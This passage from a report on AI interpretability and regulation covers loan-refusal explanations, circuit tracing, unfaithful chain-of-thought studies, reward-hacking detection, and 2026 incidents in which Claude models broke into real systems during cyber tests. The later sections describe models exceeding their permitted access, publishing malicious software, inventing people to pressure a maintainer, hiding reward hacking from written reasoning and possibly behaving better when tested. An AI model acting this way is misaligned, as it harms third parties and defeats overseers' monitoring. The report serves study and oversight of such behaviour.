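Rudin's advice is also hard to follow here, because nobody has a short, readable model that understands letters as well as a large language model does. The language model could write its own reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the decision. Researchers who examine models' internals don't always agree on how they work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network, and a third that found both were partly right. A lender could hardly give a borrower such a disputed account as the specific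 and accurate reason for a refusal.

A lender could instead have the language model read the letter and fill in a form with facts such as the number of missed payments and the months in the current job, then have a scorecard make the decision. The applicant could check each fact against her letter, even though nobody could explain how the model had extracted it. The form would leave out anything in the letter that doesn't fit it, such as an unusual explanation for a debt, so a person would need to handle those cases. But for many loans that loss would be acceptable, because the applicant would get reasons she can use.

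### The pattern across applicants

Reasons are most useful for correcting errors and contesting decisions. According to PYMNTS, if a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, and the borrower can then dispute the record with that company.

The reasons a lender gives one borrower reveal little about how it treats groups. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, as New York's hiring audits do. An official can count refusals by group without any explanation of how the AI system reached them, so Pavlidis goes too far in arguing that authorities have no way to ensure compliance without clear explanations of how AI systems reach decisions.

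American federal policy has recently moved away from checking such patterns. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces that history and criticises the CFPB for removing the test in the rule that took effect in July 2026. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims like these, as Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

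The change may not last. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Legal Defense Fund and Rouzer's own organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represent the plaintiffs. For now, a refused borrower keeps the right to accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer treats a harmful pattern alone as a violation of the Act.

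Regulators could learn more from the reasons if lenders also reported them in bulk. American mortgage lenders began doing this widely in 2018, when a federal rule required them to report the reasons for each refusal alongside the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. An official could use such data to check whether lenders cite employment history more often when refusing women than when refusing men with similar incomes. For most other loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex. This restriction makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate deliberately, but it also means that lenders and regulators have to estimate applicants' race and sex before they can look for patterns.

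## Tracing why a language model gave one answer

A lender with a points scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by reading down a column of numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes an attempt by Anthropic researchers to find the reasons for a language model's answers by following the calculation inside it. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin".

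The model could have produced the same answer in two ways. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

### Features and the replacement model

Reading the activations directly wouldn't settle the matter, because a single unit in the network often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The substitute receives the model's own activations and has to reproduce the results of the original calculation using features, which mostly correspond to concepts people can recognise. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

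Training penalises the substitute for its errors and for the amount of feature activity it uses. Suppose it can reproduce a calculation with an error of 2 using 100 features, or with an error of 1 using 400. If each active feature adds 0.01 to the penalty, the total penalties are 3 and 5, so training favours the version with 100 features. The penalty on activity keeps the number of active features down to around a hundred for each word or piece of a word, few enough for a person to begin to make sense of them.

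The penalty can also distort the result. If one feature leading straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" can replace two that pass through "Texas", the substitute model gets a smaller penalty by skipping a step that the real model takes.

Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it, but the labels are rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas case responds to text about Texas law and government, which has little to do with the question.

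The substitute also replaces only the layers that process each word separately, not the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. The researchers copied what the attention layers did on the prompt and held it fixed, so a trace can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why.

On its own, the substitute is a fairly poor copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, and the two gave the same next word about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the substitute and the original differ. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the two may still reach the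 output by different steps.

### The graph of influences

The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the final word. A feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2 to that feature. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and the uninterpretable corrections contribute 1, the "Austin" feature receives 6 in total, a third of it from "Texas" and a sixth from the corrections. With the attention layers held fixed, these direct influences add up, so the researchers don't need Shapley values to divide the total.

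Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software prunes it by removing the features and connections that contribute least to the final word. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the features and other points to a tenth of their original number and lose 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

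In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", but "Dallas" also promotes it directly. The model seems to have used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut, so neither explains the answer completely on its own.

### Swapping Texas for California

A diagram of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the real model's activations and measured the effect on its answer. They chose their labels and groups before making these measurements, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

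The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should have made no difference.

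Other swaps also worked, though some needed a stronger push, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. The swaps that needed a stronger push are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a strong enough push might force an answer that the model's ordinary calculation would never produce.

### How much a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says that understanding a trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

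At that rate, tracing every refusal by the hypothetical housing agency would be impractical. If the agency refused 10,000 people a year and each trace took three hours, the work would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time analysts. If a quarter of the traces succeeded, 7,500 people would still have no explanation. The success rate would probably be lower, since an application with letters attached is much longer than a sentence about Dallas. Each trace also covers only one word of output. That might be enough if the model wrote only "refuse", but if it wrote a page of reasoning first, the analysts would also have to trace how it arrived at that page.

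One of the paper's medical examples is closer to the decisions regulators care about. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. The trace showed that her symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the condition wasn't named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem it had also represented.

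A doctor could use that account to judge whether the suggestion made sense, but this was a textbook case. For another patient, a man with signs of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the possible diagnoses. They acknowledge that their result doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a doctor.

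### Asking the model

Asking a model for its reasons takes far less work than tracing them, but its answer can differ from what the trace shows. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one. The trace instead showed one path that put the sum near 92 and another that worked out that it ended in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, and separately developed its own way of adding numbers. Ordinary training doesn't force the two to match, so they can differ without the model hiding anything.

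A model can work backwards from a suggested answer when it writes its reasoning, even though that reasoning comes first and can affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a calculation that required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude 3.5 Haiku can't easily work out. They told the model that someone had already got a final answer of 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at that one instead. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model reached the correct result whatever they suggested.

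The trace exposed faulty reasoning that would have looked sound in the model's written answer. But the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model attended to the suggested answer, because the method leaves out the attention layers.

### Planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often written reasoning misleads in one kind of case, which a few traced examples can't show. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, while others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer.

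When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for DeepSeek.

Some answers would have changed without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how often answers moved to options other than the hinted one. Suppose that, on questions with four options, 120 answers move to the hinted option and 20 move to the other two, or 10 each. Then about 10 of the 120 probably moved by chance. If 30 chains of thought mention the hint, the admission rate is 30 out of 110, or 27 per cent, rather than 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent.

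In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in less than 2 per cent of cases. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating in those settings.

These rates cover only one kind of omission, so they don't measure how much of all written reasoning is false. A model can use a hint like these without writing anything down, so it has little need to mention it. But Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps are part of the calculation, and a monitor can read them.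 In their experiments, models needed considerable help to hide this reasoning, such as detailed strategies written by people.

This makes the chain of thought more useful for detecting a complicated plot than for explaining a simple refusal. If the housing agency's model can rate an applicant lower because of her surname without writing out that step, its chain of thought may discuss only her rent.

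An official could run a version of the hint test on that model without seeing its internals. She could change the surname on 1,000 applications, find the decisions that changed, and count how many of the written explanations for those decisions mentioned the name. If 40 decisions changed and no explanation mentioned it, she would have good evidence that the explanations left out a cause. But she would need the full chain of thought, and some companies show users only a summary.

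### Written reasoning in 2026

The argument by Emmons and colleagues depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that has been changing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

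The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can therefore be useful for monitoring without being a complete explanation. The institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

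Developers can also make the problem worse through training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A law that punished companies for alarming chains of thought could have the same effect, because the easiest way to comply would be to train models not to write them.

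### From full maps to monitoring and diagnosis

The main interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to map a whole model. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, another tool for splitting activations into features, and mostly measured its progress by how accurately the features could reproduce the activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure about whether the tools were useful.

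The team's results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team now chooses a concrete safety problem, sets a task that measures progress on it, and uses the simplest method that works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple methods worked better than complicated ones.

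Anthropic's team made a similar change. It had mainly aimed to understand a network fully by breaking it into readable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring models' activations for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their outputs or written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. The team also continues basic research into how models work internally and how training shapes them.

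An experiment in the 2025 paper shows why this might be more achievable than explaining every output. Other Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training, and not to disclose this. One flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing these flaws that was active in all 100 short chats they tried. When they gave the model the same text without the chat format, the feature was active in only one of 100 cases.

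They then suppressed this feature and several related ones, and the probability that the model would add the extra verse fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The researchers had found a cause that operated across many conversations, though they hadn't explained every word of any poem. However, they knew in advance that the hidden goal existed, which an investigator of a real model wouldn't.

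An even simpler tool, the probe, may be enough for monitoring. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward instead of doing its task, and are fast enough to use while the model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe may respond to something that tends to accompany cheating rather than to the cheating itself. That matters little if the probe only has to raise an alarm, but it would matter a great deal if someone offered its reading as the reason for a decision.

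### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, produces a list of words for the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. On the Dallas prompt, a good list from a middle layer might include "Texas", although that word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activations at one layer, and the outputs are used to compute the scores for possible words. Suppose a layer has just two activations. On average, raising the first by a small amount raises the score for "Austin" by that amount and the score for "Texas" by three times that amount. Raising the second by a small amount raises the score for "Austin" by that amount and doesn't change the score for "Texas". If the activations on a prompt are 2 and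 1, the lens gives "Texas" a score of 6 (3 × 2) and "Austin" a score of 3 (2 + 1), so "Texas" ranks first.

The averages are taken over many positions in text, some of them very noisy. If the effect on "Texas" is 2 at one position and 4 at another, the average is 3. A third position with an outlier of 60 would raise it to 22, and "Texas" might then appear in readouts where it doesn't belong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason.

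In its developers' tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. The developers present this as an early result, like one a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They have released the code, so outsiders can try the lens.

Once someone has calculated the table for a layer, reading a new prompt takes one multiplication instead of hours of analysis, so the lens is much better suited than circuit tracing to checking many outputs. But it explains less. A readout of "Texas" is evidence that the model represented Texas, but only an intervention like the swap for California could show that the representation affected the answer. The lens may also work poorly for ideas that have no convenient word, such as a preference for applicants who write like civil servants.

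### Disagreement about what is possible

Amodei is among those who expect reliable diagnosis within years. In his 2025 essay, he bet on a model scan within five to ten years and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. That goal doesn't require a complete map of the model. A doctor can find a broken bone on an X-ray without understanding every cell, and the hidden-goal experiment suggests that some problems in models may also be visible without full understanding.

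Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, expects less from interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team thinks interpretability can still provide useful evidence alongside other safety methods, and it hasn't ruled out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment.

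Some researchers think the team has given up too much. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and nobody could have planned the work of Newton or Darwin around its eventual uses. Another, who had doubted the field for years, thought its failure to meet its more ambitious goals was entirely foreseeable. So far the evidence favours Nanda's position. The best results have come from partly understanding particular behaviours, and two teams that had strong reasons to want a complete account have stopped making it their main goal.

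The disagreement matters less to a regulator than it may seem, because on either view someone needs to check a company's claim that it found a problem or found none. Lan and colleagues argue that the field should first develop standards for auditing its own claims. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had already warned that the field leaves a lot of room for subjective interpretation unless hypotheses are thoroughly tested, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions.

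As basic checks, Lan and colleagues suggest that researchers test an explanation on altered and unfamiliar prompts, report failures as well as favourable examples, run the method on a random model to see whether it still appears to find something, and intervene to show that a supposed cause has an effect. The Dallas trace does well on intervention. It does poorly on reporting failures because it was selected as a success, although the researchers did give the overall success rate.

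An auditor would also have to examine choices that look like technical details. A common experiment disrupts a model, restores one part at a time, and measures how far the right answer recovers. Suppose the disrupted model gives the right answer, "Austin", a 2 per cent chance, "Sacramento" 49 per cent, and all other words combined 49 per cent. Restoring part A raises the score for "Austin" by 1 and lowers the score for "Sacramento" by 3. Restoring part B raises the score for "Austin" by 2 and changes nothing else.

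| Part restored | Change in the gap between "Austin" and "Sacramento" | New probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 10% |
| B | 2 points | 13% |

Part A looks more important if the researcher measures the gap in scores, but part B does if she measures the probability. Both measurements are correct, so a company that wanted to blame one part of its model could pick the measurement that suited it, just as a lender can choose between post hoc explanations.

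Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They point to medicine and genetics, which have shared standards for grading evidence and reporting experiments. But they think people should test and refine such a system in practice before anyone adopts or trusts it. A law passed now couldn't simply require companies to follow the field's standards, because the field hasn't agreed on any.

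### What a law could ask for now

A legislature could require a developer that relies on interpretability in its safety case to disclose its methods, their coverage and their error rates. Coverage means how many outputs the developer examined, how it chose them, and how many it explained. If it examined 40 suspicious outputs, satisfactorily explained 10 and confirmed 8 of those explanations by intervention, it should have to publish all three numbers. A report that described only the 8 could be accurate and still make the method seem much more capable than it is.

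Error rates are harder to get, because nobody knows the true reasons for most outputs. Developers can measure them on models in which someone has planted a fault, as Anthropic planted the hidden goal. Suppose a company gives its investigators 20 models, 10 of which have a planted fault. The investigators shouldn't know which ones. If they find 7 of the faults and wrongly report a fault in one of the sound models, they have missed 30 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the sound models. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a regulator should treat these figures as optimistic.

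A law could also make developers report how monitorable each new model's written reasoning is compared with the previous model's, and whether they trained the model on how that reasoning looked. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that comparing monitorability is feasible, and developers should know from their own records how they trained the model. Neither disclosure would require them to explain any particular answer.

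Regulators can themselves check some claims about methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that produces these graphs for popular models whose weights anyone can download. An official could use it to learn how often tracing fails on text like housing applications before accepting a supplier's claim that it works. As with steering, checking Claude or GPT would still require the company's cooperation.

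No law could usefully demand a complete and faithful explanation of each output today. The best published method failed on about three-quarters of the prompts its inventors tried, and even when it worked, it left out attention. Faster computers and AI assistants may cut the hours each trace takes, but they won't by themselves settle what counts as a complete explanation. Lan and colleagues cite research suggesting that several accounts of a model's internals can match the same behaviour equally well. If a company submitted one of them as the full reason for refusing someone housing support, an official would have no agreed way to check whether it was the right one.

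## The investigations of Claude's unauthorised intrusions in 2026

Researchers could need a few hours to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the single word "Austin". In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain a run of almost 1,900 actions in which a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real computers while describing them in its reasoning as simulated. This was one of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

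All four happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

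| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs, copying user data and deleting a record | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
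| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in its own tests between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given the models internet access, so none had to escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

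Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Also, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

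### Finding the incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day. When Anthropic published this account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so a regulator relying on complaints would not have learned of it from them.

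The search had relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate independently. They included the incident with Opus 4.6, which dated from January. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore made the company's account more complete before the investigators started work.

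Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

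The search found the four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it worked. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. Anthropic could better estimate how many incidents it misses by hiding invented ones among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. A company that searches badly will report few incidents even if the law requires it to report them, so a regulator needs to know how the company searched as well as what it found.

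### What the transcripts showed

Anthropic's July account relied on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its given limits. Anthropic was also encouraged that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own.

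By September Anthropic had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment as well as the faulty configuration. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm.

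A closer reading of the Mythos 5 transcript supported the change. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that if the internet was real, publishing the software would be a real attack and wrong. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

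To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, this conclusion appeared clearly in the model's reasoning for about 1 per cent. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't while working on the task.

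The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about its situation. Its answers depended on how they asked. It acknowledged possible harm to real systems 13 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. An investigator who asked only once could therefore have reached a different conclusion from one who worded the question differently or asked a follow-up.

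### Rerunning the incidents with changed conditions

The researchers learned more about causes by changing one thing in a transcript and letting the model continue from there. They repeated this many times with and without the change to measure whether it affected what the model did. The results were clearest for Opus 4.7.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still engaged with the real company's system |
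|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The 23 per cent consisted almost entirely of reading, such as browsing public pages. Opus 4.7 had apparently gone ahead because it assumed it was authorised. Its reasoning had hardly mentioned authorisation, so no one could have established this from the transcript alone.

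Mythos 5 responded differently. The researchers reran it from the moment before it committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the possibility that the target was real appeared in its reasoning in 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11 per cent. But it continued acting outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the signs. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

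A line stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already been doing so.

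Reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. The researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, for up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions. But it might never have stopped if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

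These experiments have weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies, and the model being tested may have detected something odd in the edited transcripts. AI graders classified most of the results, and people couldn't check them all. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns, because researchers have more experience with those two kinds of evidence. For questions about causes, though, the reruns seem more convincing. Anthropic went wrong in July by trusting the written reasoning, and a grader's mistakes can't easily explain a large difference between two sets of reruns, since the same grader judged both.

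### What the internals added

Anthropic also looked for mismatches between Mythos 5's statements and its activations. The main tool it used turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. At 234 points in the run, the model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these points (19 per cent), the tool's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although the model expressed no doubt in the surrounding text that it was simulated.

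That might mean the model represented something it didn't write down. But the tool's output can be false, and interpreting the 19 per cent requires knowing how often the tool produces such remarks when an environment really is simulated. A second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. It detected signs of uncertainty slightly more often than in a matched comparison (11.6 per cent against 8.2 per cent).

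In 4 per cent of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the language tool repeatedly described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, since the model was writing an argument at the time and the tool may have described only the text.

Anthropic considers the evidence from Claude's internals inconclusive on its own. Its main findings rest on the transcripts, the questions and the reruns, and would hold without the internals. The evidence that is hardest for an outsider to obtain therefore contributed the least in this case, though better tools could change that.

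### Training, and the dispute over newer models

Anthropic went through its training records to find out why Mythos 5 was more reckless than other Claude models. It found no single cause, but it did find a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included a few exercises that rewarded the model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. The other left them out, because Anthropic doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

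Anthropic now calls this a mistake. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these exercises. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the model Anthropic released. A regulator would have good reason to want to know about such a choice, but a summary of training data or a list of test scores for the released model would probably not reveal it.

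Anthropic also credits better training for the behaviour of its newer models. In a simulated version of the incidents, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which came before Mythos 5, did so in only 21 and 22 per cent. The newer models did better than these two on a separate test of whether models try to get out of a closed environment.

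AISI explains the improvement differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they detected that they were being tested.

A model that decides its surroundings are fake may conclude that nobody can get hurt and go ahead with an attack, but it may behave better if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the environment was fake less often than Mythos 5 did, and attacked less often even when they had reached that conclusion. These results fit the training explanation but don't rule out AISI's, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

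A more direct check would be to suppress the newer models' internal representation of being tested and see whether they behaved worse, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. AISI would need Anthropic's help to do this and can't count on getting it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed AISI.

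The two organisations agree on more than they dispute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's exercise in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model concludes in its reasoning that nothing is real. That seems right, because Mythos 5's stated belief had little effect on what it did.

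### METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of the danger from its models published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It reasons that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

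METR reviewed that argument in October, in the lightweight exercise for which it saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve, whereas good evidence about alignment or safeguards might last longer.

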